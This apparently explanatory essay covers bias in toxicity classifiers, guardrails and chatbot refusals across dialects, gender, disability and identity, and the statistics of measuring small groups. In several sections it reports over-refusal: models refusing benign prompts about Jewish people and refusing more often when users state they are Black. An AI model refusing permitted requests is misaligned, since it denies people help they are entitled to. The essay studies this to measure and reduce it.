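A classifier learns which words and phrases tend to accompany harmful text. Suppose a developer trains one on 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. The word "deaf" appears in 50 comments, and 40 of those are toxic. Based on that word alone, a comment containing "deaf" has an 80% chance of being toxic, compared with 10% for comments in general. A real classifier also uses the other words, but "deaf" still raises the toxicity score, so the classifier may flag "my deaf sister passed her driving test".

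If the developer adds 350 harmless comments that mention deafness, the toxic share falls to 40 out of 400, or 10%, and the word no longer signals toxicity. Adding 100 more insults instead raises the share to 93% and makes the false positives worse.

The same classifier can also miss abuse. The retirement speech about a deaf colleague who mishears orders contains no insulting words. If the training data has no similar jokes labelled harmful, the classifier has little basis for recognising them, so the developer needs more harmful examples. Developers who want to collect "more data about deaf people" therefore have to decide which error to fix, and probably need both harmful and harmless examples.

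*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) describes a toxicity classifier that wrongly flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "gay". These words were far more common in the toxic comments in its training data than in comments overall. Adding harmless text with the same words to the training data reduced the error.

Sap and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that raters had labelled tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets, and that classifiers trained on those labels did the same. Extra data alone would not fix this problem.

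### A retraining experiment with dialects

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied filters that check written prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 toxic prompts and 2,400 harmless ones in five English dialects. One existing filter flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. But the rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English. Random typos that altered the prompts by a similar amount barely affected the filter, so it was reacting to something about particular dialects rather than to unusual spelling.

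OpenAI's moderation tool made the opposite error, catching 30.0% of the toxic prompts in standard English but 26.9% in African American English. Kim and colleagues also count it as a failure that a third filter, LatentGuard, caught 52% of toxic prompts in African American English and 37% in standard English. That seems wrong to me, because the prompts were toxic and the filter did better on the dialect.

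The researchers then trained new versions of the first filter on different mixtures of standard English and dialect. They kept the total amount of data fixed and trained ten versions on each mixture. The table shows the average difference between the share of harmless prompts flagged in each dialect and the share flagged in standard English.

| Training data | Average gap in false positives |
|---|---|
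| 100% standard English | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% standard English | 5.2 points |
| 99% standard English | 0.1 points |
| Equal shares of standard English and the five dialects | 0.0 points |

Only the training mixture changed, so this is good evidence of cause. About 40 dialect prompts (1% of the training data, or eight per dialect) were enough to fix the problem here, but real filters would probably need far more. After training on some dialect, the filters classified almost every prompt correctly, which suggests that the toxic prompts were easy to tell from the harmless ones (captions of ordinary photographs). GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect prompts in both the training and the test data, so a filter could learn GPT-5.4's version of Jamaican English without learning how Jamaicans write.

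The experiment supports only part of the thin-coverage argument. Leaving out the dialects caused false positives, but the retrained filters caught toxic prompts about equally well in every dialect, even when their training data contained no dialect. The mechanism also differs from the one in the "deaf" example. Without dialect in the toxic training prompts, the filter couldn't have learned from them that dialect was a sign of harm. It may have learned that association earlier, because the researchers started from a model already trained on general text. Or a filter may be unpredictable on language it has never seen, which would fit the large differences between the ten versions.

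### Flagged mentions of women and transgender people

Developers use classifiers at two stages. A pretraining filter removes text before a language model learns from it, and a guardrail checks prompts and replies once the model is in use. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. The three guardrails and a filter made from a list of sexual words all flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often:

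| System | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |
| Sexual word list | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |

These rates are high because the analysis used only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. They don't mean that Qwen3Guard would flag two-thirds of everything people write about being transgender.

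The sentences about different groups also differed in content. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of the Central American sentences contained a term from the sexual word list. Many may have come from pornography or escort advertisements, in which case the region was not the only reason Llama Guard 3 flagged them. The same could be true of some sentences about women and transgender people.

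Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. This suggests many false positives, but the students were deciding whether to remove a document, not whether it was harmless. Stranisci and colleagues also chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them. They don't report the students' decisions by group, so readers can't tell whether the false positive rate was higher for transgender people than for cisgender people.

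The audit therefore shows a difference, but not that thin coverage caused it. It also suggests how thin coverage could get worse. If a pretraining filter removes harmless text about transgender people, the next model will be trained on less of it, and a larger share of the remaining text about them may be hostile. A guardrail built on that model could then make the same error.

### Refusals and harmful replies in 21 open models

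*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused benign prompts (over-refusal) and how often they answered toxic prompts with unsafe content (harmful compliance). Another language model judged the replies. The two rates were almost unrelated across models (the correlation was −0.03), so a model that refuses more benign prompts isn't necessarily better at handling toxic ones safely.

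Overall refusal rates are hard to compare between groups, because a model should refuse many toxic prompts. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of benign ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 40% of those about another, it will refuse 58% of the first set and 42% of the second, although it treats the groups identically. The audit corrects for this by giving every group the same mix of prompts:

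adjusted refusal rate = (refusal rate on the group's benign prompts × benign share of the whole test) + (refusal rate on its toxic prompts × toxic share of the whole test)

If half of the whole test is toxic, the adjusted rate is 50% for both groups. The audit then calculates a gap:

Δ = unadjusted refusal rate − adjusted refusal rate

Δ measures how much the mix of prompts distorted the comparison. In the example, it is +8 points for the first group and −8 for the second. The chatbot in the example protects both groups equally, so it would be a mistake to read a positive Δ as over-protection of the group, as one of the audit's tables does. Most of the published Δ values are below one point. The over-refusal and harmful-compliance rates don't need this adjustment because each uses only one type of prompt.

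Over-refusal rates differed between groups. On ToxiGen, a large set of machine-generated statements about 13 groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.61% overall. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. Safety training with many antisemitic examples and few harmless mentions of Jewish people could explain these refusals, but the audit did not examine the training data.

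The audit also concludes that models protect disabled people less well than prominent racial and religious groups. Airavata, a small Indian model, answered 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability with unsafe content, the highest rate of any model for any group. But its rate for physical disability was 3.95%, slightly below its average for all groups.

The other models don't support the general claim. Of the 22 models in the audit's table, 19 had a harmful-compliance rate below 1% for mental disability. Airavata was the only model for which a disability group had the highest rate outright, though Qwen-2-7B had a four-way tie for highest at 0.03%. DeepSeek-R1-7B's lowest rate was for mental disability, at 0.05%, or about five unsafe replies.

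Differences this small also depend on the choice of judge. When a second model judged the replies, Llama-3.1-8B's overall harmful-compliance rate rose from 0.11% to 1.12%. This tenfold increase is larger than most of the gaps between groups.

Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the audit did not test the leading commercial chatbots. Its results are a reason to check each model for weak protection of disabled people, but they don't show that current chatbots share this weakness.

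### Refusals when users state their identity

Haq and Saldías, whose comparison of stated identity with dialect came up earlier, also published the refusal rate for each version of their prompts. Only one of their two models, Gemma 3 12B, ever refused. They gave it 2,201 unfinished sentences to complete in each version:

| How the user asked | Refused |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no identity stated | 4.5% |
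| Instruction in African American English | 5.4% |
| Instruction in Singaporean English | 0.8% |
| Said he was Black | 28.9% |
| Said he was white | 20.7% |
| Said he was Singaporean | 18.8% |

Writing a request in African American English instead of standard English made almost no difference to the refusal rate. Adding a white user's statement of his identity raised the rate by 16 points, so something about the statement must have mattered regardless of race. The statement also included the user's sex, his job and a request for help, any of which could have contributed to the increase. The eight-point difference between Black and white users is stronger evidence of unequal treatment, because their statements differed by only one word.

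"Refused" is also a broad term here. Only 38 of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals were explicit statements that the model couldn't or wouldn't help. In nearly all the others, the model avoided the task another way, such as by asking for the full prompt. These responses are still a nuisance for the user, but an overcautious safety filter may not have caused them.

Thin coverage alone doesn't explain these results. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. If rarity alone caused refusals, prompts in the dialect should have been refused much more often than prompts in standard English. The experiment didn't change the training data, so it can't explain the eight-point gap between Black and white users.

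### Missed abuse of women and disabled people

Swapping identity terms can also show whether a classifier misses more abuse of one group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, did this with 325 hateful sentence patterns from HateCheck, each written for seven groups. They tested four recent language models as classifiers. For each pattern, they compared the error for one group with the average error for the other six:

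excess miss rate = group's miss rate − average miss rate for the other six groups

All four models had an overall accuracy above 95%, but Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements about women (9%), compared with an average of about 1% for the other groups. This gap was 8.3 points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash showed no clear gap. None of the models clearly missed abuse of disabled, gay or transgender people more often than abuse of other groups.

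The models' explanations suggest what went wrong. Hy4 treated a statement of disgust at "women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same statement about transgender people hate speech. It made this kind of distinction in 22 of the 30 missed patterns. A model's explanation may not show how it reached its decision, but the contrast is hard to dismiss because the sentences differ only in the group they name.

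Women are not a thinly covered group, since they surely appear in training data far more often than transgender people or immigrants do. One possible explanation is the reverse of the "deaf" example. People may complain about particular women in so many ordinary conversations that the word "women" has become a weak sign of hate. Another possibility is that the people who labelled the training data treated misogyny as a private quarrel. Wang and Song didn't test either explanation.

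When HateCheck's definition of hate speech was added to the prompt, the gap for women shrank slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic but doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Listing protected groups in a prompt may therefore widen the gap for groups the list leaves out.

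Controlling the sentences also changed the results for harmless text. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. When Wang and Song used only the patterns that all seven groups shared, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points. Most of the original errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The audit of web sentences may have had a similar problem, since it did not match sentences across groups.

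Abuse of disabled people is often less blunt than most of HateCheck's statements. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 175 ableist comments and 25 harmless ones, drawing on social media and on disabled people's own accounts. They had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and several AI systems rate the comments' toxicity from 1 to 10. Disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average of 7.1, and non-disabled raters gave them 6.0. Llama 3.1 averaged 6.9, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.5, GPT-4 Turbo 6.3 and Gemini Flash 5.3.

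The language models did fairly well on slurs and threats but underrated the harm in comments that sounded kind. Disabled raters gave 9.7 to a comment that called autism a gift that makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.8. This may explain why disability looked like a problem in this study but not in HateCheck. The funny retirement speech is closer to the autism comment than to a slur, so a classifier could do well on HateCheck and still fail to flag the speech.

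Three commercial toxicity classifiers gave the ableist comments much lower average scores, between 3.3 and 4.0. The gap overstates the classifiers' error, because a classifier's score usually estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, while the human raters judged how toxic it was. But Phutane and colleagues found only low to moderate correlations between the classifiers' scores and the disabled raters' scores (0.36 to 0.57), so the difference in scale can't fully explain the disagreement.

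Models also sometimes overestimated ableism. One comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled raters gave it 1.3 for ableism, while Claude gave it 6.6. A filter with the same tendency would block disabled people who explain what offends them.

The study can't show that thin coverage of disability caused these errors. It had no comparable set of racist or sexist comments, so the models may be equally bad at recognising polite insults to any group. Another possible cause is that the models learned from labels supplied mostly by non-disabled people. That would fit the finding that toxicity ratings from GPT-4, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly from those of the non-disabled raters. All of these models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

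### Reclaimed slurs and other languages

Reclaimed slurs are hard for filters to classify because the same word can express affection or hatred. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems and an older classifier called Perspective API on 300 social media posts. Each post contained a slur against Black people, gay people or women, and members of those communities had judged whether the use was reclaimed. Agreement between the systems and the majority of raters ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance level. It was highest for the slur against women and lowest for the one against Black people.

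The most extreme system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. But its developers built it to check requests to a chatbot, and the comparison tested it on social media posts. The comparison also counted any harmful flag as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, even if something else in the post triggered the flag.

Chance and Chang suggest that the systems may reflect the priority given to whiteness in training data and labels, though they say their results can't establish the cause. Noise in the human labels could also explain part of the ranking. The posts came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, in which agreement among the raters was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. When raters agree this little, even a perfect system would struggle to match their majority vote. The systems' performance follows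 the same order as the raters' agreement, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the systems.

Giving the systems more guidance had mixed results. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language doesn't break its rules, it became better at accepting reclaimed uses but also more lenient towards derogatory ones, which increases the risk of missing real abuse. The instruction mostly made the filter less strict, without making it much better at telling the two apart.

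There is less evidence about languages other than English. Kim and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation tool on translated prompts. It caught 31.9% of toxic prompts in standard German but only 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. The drop from standard German to Bavarian was larger than the drop from standard English to standard Arabic. A company that tests only the standard version of each language could miss some of its tool's worst results.

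One possible answer is a filter trained on local data. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail trained on data from Taiwan, about 7% of which was unsafe. The version that kept this natural proportion raised fewer false alarms than one trained on a more even mix of safe and unsafe examples, and was still competitive at finding unsafe text. Both versions used Taiwanese data, so the comparison shows the effect of the mix rather than of local coverage. Like the "deaf" example, though, it suggests that a team that collects mainly harmful examples from a new community may end up with a filter that flags too much of what the community says.

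### What retraining could show about disability

The experiment with dialects could serve as a model for other groups. To test whether thin coverage causes errors about disability, researchers could train five versions of the same classifier. The first would use the original data. The others would replace the same small number of examples with:

- harmless conversations that mention disability
- harmful conversations about disabled people, including polite insults
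- equal numbers of both
- new conversations about unrelated subjects, to check that any improvement doesn't come from fresh data in general.

The researchers would repeat each version several times, because dialect results varied so much between runs. They would also need test conversations from a different source, ideally written by disabled people, and would report false positives and missed harm separately. If missed harm fell in the third version but not in the fifth, thin coverage of abuse would be at least part of the cause. If false positives rose at the same time, the classifier might just have become stricter about any mention of disability.

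To find out whether a classifier's errors come from thin coverage or from the labels, researchers should have disabled and non-disabled raters label the same new conversations, then train the classifier separately on each set of labels. If errors fall only when it is trained on the disabled raters' labels, that would point to a labelling problem, and a developer could improve the classifier without collecting more conversations. The same test would be useful for abuse aimed at women, which some classifiers miss even though the data probably mentions women often.

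Outside researchers can run this experiment on small classifiers and downloadable models, but only the developers can run it on the leading commercial chatbots. Developers could take the simpler step of publishing how many harmless and how many harmful examples in their safety training data mention each group. Auditors could then check whether the groups with the fewest examples have the highest error rates.

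## Can results for small groups be trusted?

The groups with the fewest examples in a classifier's training data often have the fewest in its test data too, so their error rates are the least certain. Harm rates have the same problem, because a percentage calculated from ten conversations may be very far from the rate that a thousand would give.

### What ten conversations can show

Suppose ten deaf people each have one conversation with a chatbot, and two of the conversations contain harm. The measured harm rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 56%. (If researchers repeated the test many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.) The result is therefore consistent with a chatbot that harms one deaf user in 40 or more than half of them.

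Even when a small test finds no harms, the true rate may not be zero. A chatbot that does harm in 3% of conversations has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 100 conversations without any (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so finding no harms in 100 conversations is still consistent with a true rate of about 3%. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide three by the number of conversations.

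The textbook formula for an interval is unreliable in these cases. For two harms in ten, it gives −5% to 45%, and for no harms in 100, it gives 0% to 0%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) tested several formulas on simulated data. With fewer than 50 cases and a high success rate, the textbook intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The Clopper–Pearson (used for the 2.5% to 56% above), Wilson (which gives 6% to 51%) and Agresti–Coull formulas did much better.

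Measuring how much harm a classifier misses takes even more data, because only the harmful cases count toward the estimate. By Anglin's figures, if a classifier catches 80% of harmful cases, a team needs about 60 such cases to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points, and about 245 to get within five. If 5% of the conversations about deaf people are harmful, the team would have to label about 1,200 conversations to get within ten points and 4,900 to get within five.

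### How many judgements a comparison needs

Comparing two groups is harder than measuring one. In STAR, in-group raters found hate speech in 50% of cases and out-group raters in 41%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size (80% power), a study needs about 480 independent judgements from each group:

judgements per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power.

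With 50 judgements per group, the study would detect the gap about 15% of the time. Whenever it did, it would exaggerate the gap, because a difference has to reach about 19 points to be significant in a sample that small. So when a small study reports a large difference between groups, the difference may be real but much smaller than reported.

Detecting a small difference between groups takes a very large sample. In STAR, the two kinds of rater differed by only three percentage points on stereotypes (44% and 41%). Detecting a difference of that size would take about 4,300 judgements per group, which is more than half the number of dialogues in the project. STAR's null result on stereotypes is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of rater agree.

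Testing many groups further increases the number of judgements needed. If a team makes ten independent comparisons at the 5% threshold and no real differences exist, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a 1% threshold for each comparison cuts that chance to about 10%, but raises the requirement from 480 judgements to about 710.

### When 3,850 judgements are worth 107

These calculations assume independent judgements, and one person's judgements are not independent. A strict rater tends to be strict all day, so the rater's hundredth judgement adds less information than a new person's first one. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

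design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is how similar one rater's judgements are to each other. If ρ is 0, a rater's judgements are no more alike than judgements by different people, and if it is 1, each judgement after that rater's first adds no information. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgements.

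In the second part of DICES, where everyone rated the same 350 conversations, a typical combination of race and gender had about 11 raters, or 3,850 judgements. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 349 × 0.1 = 35.9, and the 3,850 judgements give about as much information as 107 independent ones. The value of 0.1 is an assumption and may be too low. If ρ is 0.2, the equivalent number falls to about 54.

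With so few raters, even 107 is too high. Anglin recommends a further correction for the number of raters, which lowers the figure to about 83. Suppose those 11 raters called 20% of the replies unsafe. Treating every judgement as independent gives an interval of 19% to 21%, while the corrected interval is 13% to 30%.

Adding conversations can't fix this. As *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out for repeated ratings, the information from one source can never exceed 1/ρ independent ratings. At a ρ of 0.1, a rater who judges a million conversations is worth at most ten people who judge one each. The table shows what it would take to reach the 480 independent judgements that STAR's gap requires:

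| Judgements per rater | Worth in independent judgements | Raters needed per group | Total judgements per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 480 | 480 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 92 | 920 |
| 35 | 8.0 | 61 | 2,135 |
| 350 | 9.7 | 50 | 17,500 |

A team that can find only 30 deaf raters can't reach the target, however many judgements each rater makes. If it can find more, asking 92 people for ten judgements each takes far less rating time than asking 50 people for 350 each, but the team has to find and screen almost twice as many people.

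Prompts can be clustered as well. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to tests built from templates. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 290 independent ones. A test that swaps identity terms into a few sentences can therefore have a smaller effective sample than its prompt count suggests.

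### Whether GPT-4 matched some groups better than others

Developers increasingly use language models to rate harm, so it matters whether the models' ratings are closer to some people's than to others'. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, tested this with 112 DICES raters in ten groups defined by race and gender.

GPT-4's safety ratings correlated at 0.59 with the average of all the raters. The median rater correlated with that average at 0.51, so GPT-4 was closer to the consensus than most raters were. The average of three randomly chosen raters correlated at 0.72. These results are for a model from early 2024, and current models may do better or worse.

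Movva and colleagues then correlated GPT-4's ratings with each group's average ratings. To see how much the correlations would vary by chance, they shuffled the raters' race and gender labels 5,000 times and recalculated. All ten real correlations fell within the ranges that shuffling produced, but those ranges were wide. For Latina raters, any correlation between 0.44 and 0.64 would have looked like chance, so GPT-4 could have agreed with them noticeably less than with other groups without the test detecting it.

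The groups' averages were too noisy for a comparison with GPT-4 to reveal small differences between groups. When Movva and colleagues split all the raters into two random halves of 56, the halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95. That implies a correlation of only about 0.79 between the averages of two random panels of 11 from the same pool.

They also asked GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the real differences between the groups, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to replace a missing group with a model.

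*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on the same conversations. It took three human ratings of a conversation, replaced one with a model's rating, and checked whether disagreement within the panel rose by no more than 10%. Four models passed when the panels came from all the raters: two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. *AltRA-Test* then repeated the test separately in 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender or race, and only Gemma passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latino raters.

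That looks like the disparity Movva and colleagues couldn't detect, but the evidence is weak. The three models failed only narrowly, and failing means the test couldn't rule out a meaningful loss of agreement, not that it found one. Some groups had as few as seven raters, and the test resamples conversations and labels but not raters, so it can't show whether another seven people from the same group would give the same result.

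Research on other datasets doesn't settle the matter:

- *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models on four tasks and found no clear bias towards any gender, race or level of education.
- In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), one model's error rate ranged from 26% to 35% across four ethnic groups, but a spread that wide could easily have arisen by chance. None of the paper's 21 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests.
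- *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) did find a pattern in content moderation. On three of its datasets, models were consistently least like men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most like women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

Nobody yet knows whether model raters agree with some groups more than others on chatbot safety, and reanalysing data from the same 11 or so people per group won't answer that question.

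### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is oversampling, which means recruiting more of a small group than its share of the population. No other remedy adds information about the group, but oversampling is expensive. If 2% of the people on a recruitment platform belong to the group, finding 92 of them means screening about 4,600 people. A team that gives more work to the few members it has already found will soon reach the 1/ρ ceiling.

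Reweighting is easy, but it can make the overall rate depend heavily on very few people. Suppose deaf people are 5% of a chatbot's users, and 100 people take part in a test with one conversation each. If five of them are deaf, each has a weight of 1. If only two are deaf, each has a weight of 2.5, and a single deaf participant has a weight of 5. If that one person's conversation goes badly, the overall harm rate rises by five percentage points. The weighted sample is still equivalent to about 86 equally weighted people, but the team knows almost nothing about deaf users. If no deaf people took part, reweighting could not make up for their absence.

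A multilevel model can pool information across groups. It moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has less data:

pooled estimate = overall rate + B × (group's own rate − overall rate)

B = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance of the group's rate)

Suppose the overall harm rate is 5% and group rates typically differ from it by about five percentage points. If a group has two harms in ten conversations, its measured rate is 20%, but B, the weight on that rate, is about 0.34, so the pooled estimate is about 10%. With 20 harms in 100 conversations, the measured rate is still 20%, but B is 0.84 and the pooled estimate is 17.6%.

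Averaged across many groups, these pooled estimates are closer to the truth than the raw rates, because an extreme rate in a small group is often due to chance. But they are less accurate for a small group whose rate really is unusual. If the chatbot does harm deaf users 20% of the time, the pooled estimate will be about 10% until someone collects more data. A team that pools should therefore publish the raw counts as well.

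The crudest remedy for small groups is to merge them. Suppose a chatbot harms 16 of 40 deaf testers and none of 40 blind testers. Merged into "disabled", they have a harm rate of 20%, with an interval of about 13% to 30%. The interval is fairly narrow, but it excludes both groups' measured rates, 40% and 0%. Movva and colleagues note the same trade-off for race, where finer categories might reveal disparities that broad ones hide but would leave even fewer raters in each.

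Merging groups can still make sense if they have the same problem. Deaf people and people who can't speak may both be unable to use a telephone helpline, so a team testing chatbot advice to call one could reasonably combine them. The team should choose the categories before looking at the results, because otherwise it can keep merging groups until a gap appears or disappears.

### Simulating the people who are missing

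Some researchers would rather simulate the missing people with a language model. In "silicon sampling", they describe a person to the model, such as a woman in her thirties, and ask it to answer as she would. This costs very little, and they can simulate as many participants as they need.

The best case for using models to estimate a group's judgements comes from *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026). They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with the judgements of at least 50 people from each group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgements.

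Matching four women's average is a low bar for a model. If 30% of women would call a comment toxic, the average of four women's yes-or-no answers will typically miss that figure by about 23 points. A model that always answered 53% would do just as well. Asking 50 women would typically reduce the error to six or seven points, but asking the model again would still give 53%. The researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend models mainly when a project can afford only a few human judgements.

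Simulation also worked worst for small groups, where it would be most useful. On DICES, the model that Amin and colleagues tested made larger errors as groups became more specific, and its errors were generally larger for less common racial groups. Some of that increase may come from the human averages, which are noisier for smaller groups. But in a separate comparison, people were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently.

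A model's errors can also make the people it simulates less like real people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities. For each identity, they collected answers from people with that identity and from outsiders imitating them. They then used six measures for each model to check which set its answers resembled more.

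When the question was about life with a particular identity, the simulated answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true for non-binary people in 16 of 24. When asked about immigration, one simulated person with impaired vision mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. A sighted person might imagine that answer, but it has little to do with immigration policy.

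Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text rarely states who wrote it. A text that mentions a "blind person" may well have a sighted author. They also found that models' answers for a group vary less than real people's answers. Training rewards the most likely wording, so minority opinions within a minority group tend to disappear. Making the output more random helped but didn't restore the full range of answers.

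The study found no such misportrayal when models labeled text, for instance as toxic, because the assigned identity barely changed their labels. Its results are therefore a stronger warning against simulated writers than against simulated raters. A simulated deaf user might mention deafness in every message, and a test built from those messages would miss the failures that occur when a deaf person doesn't mention it. The problem with simulated raters is that the assigned identity has too little effect. If a simulated deaf rater gives the same labels as the model does by default, the simulation adds nothing.

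*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, covering 45 models and 20 datasets of human answers. A score of 100 means the model predicted exactly how a group's answers were distributed, and 0 means it did no better than assuming every answer was equally popular. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. If a yes-or-no question split people 80 to 20, a model that predicted 62 to 38 would score about 40.

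Five leading models all scored lower when simulating a specific group than when simulating the general population. The average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious people were and 1.2 for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups disagreed, so the drops would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. They couldn't test intersectional groups because even their large surveys had too few people in each. Researchers are most tempted to simulate a group when they can't recruit its members, and then they have no human answers to check the simulation against.

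SimBench tested models from early 2025 or before, but newer ones still had trouble in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026), which compared real and simulated people's full sets of answers to 100 survey questions. For the real people who were hardest to match, it divided their distance from the nearest simulated person by their distance from the nearest other real person. A ratio of 1 would be as good as a fresh human sample, and higher is worse. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 across two American surveys. A simple program that drew each answer separately at random, in proportion to how many real people gave it, scored better on both surveys (1.16 and 1.25). Stronger models narrowed the gap, but none beat a statistical model that also took account of how pairs of answers go together.

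The errors are also uneven across groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a study in which simulations of Singaporeans were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that telling a model which group to imitate improved its match with the groups it already matched best and worsened its match with the others. It concludes that such prompts cannot replace recruiting people from the group.

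Running the simulation more often doesn't add people to the sample. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. A developer who reports 1,000 simulated deaf users has consulted one model, so a confidence interval based on a sample size of 1,000 would be meaningless.

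Models can still reduce the work for people who take part. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats a model's ratings as extra measurements alongside human ones, and shows that even a modest match between the two lowers the number of human reviews needed. But if a team overestimates that match from a small pilot, it will collect too few reviews. This is a particular risk for small groups, because their pilots are the smallest. A model could also draft prompts for deaf testers to correct, as long as nobody counts the drafts as evidence from deaf users.

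### What to report for a small group

A dataset's authors can't always recruit enough people, but they can always show how much they know. For each group, a reader needs the number of people, the number of conversations, the number judged harmful, and an interval that allows for repeated contributions by the same person. An invented chatbot test might report:

| Writers | People | Conversations | Harmful | 95% interval |
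|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disability | 900 | 900 | 45 (5%) | 4% to 7% |
| Deaf | 10 | 10 | 2 (20%) | 2.5% to 56% |
| Blind | 3 | 30 | 0 | 0% to 71%, counting people |
| Deafblind | 0 | 0 | Not measured | None |

The row for blind writers shows why the number of conversations and the number of people both matter. If the thirty conversations were independent, finding no harm in them would put the upper limit at about 12%. But they came from only three people, too few to estimate how similar one person's conversations are to each other. Counting people is more cautious. None of the three encountered harm, which is compatible with as many as 71% of blind users encountering some.

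If nobody tested the chatbot with deafblind writers, their result should be marked "not measured", because a blank cell or a zero could be mistaken for a finding of no harm. Authors should also distinguish groups that had no participants from groups they never asked about. PRISM may well have included deaf participants, but its standard demographic questions didn't cover disability, so its harm rate for deaf people is unknown.

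For very small groups, exact counts can reveal who took part. Authors can instead write "fewer than five people, not measured" and withhold the result. If participants consent, publishing an anonymous ID for each writer and rater is more useful than any table, because other researchers can calculate ρ themselves and combine the few deaf participants in one dataset with those in another.
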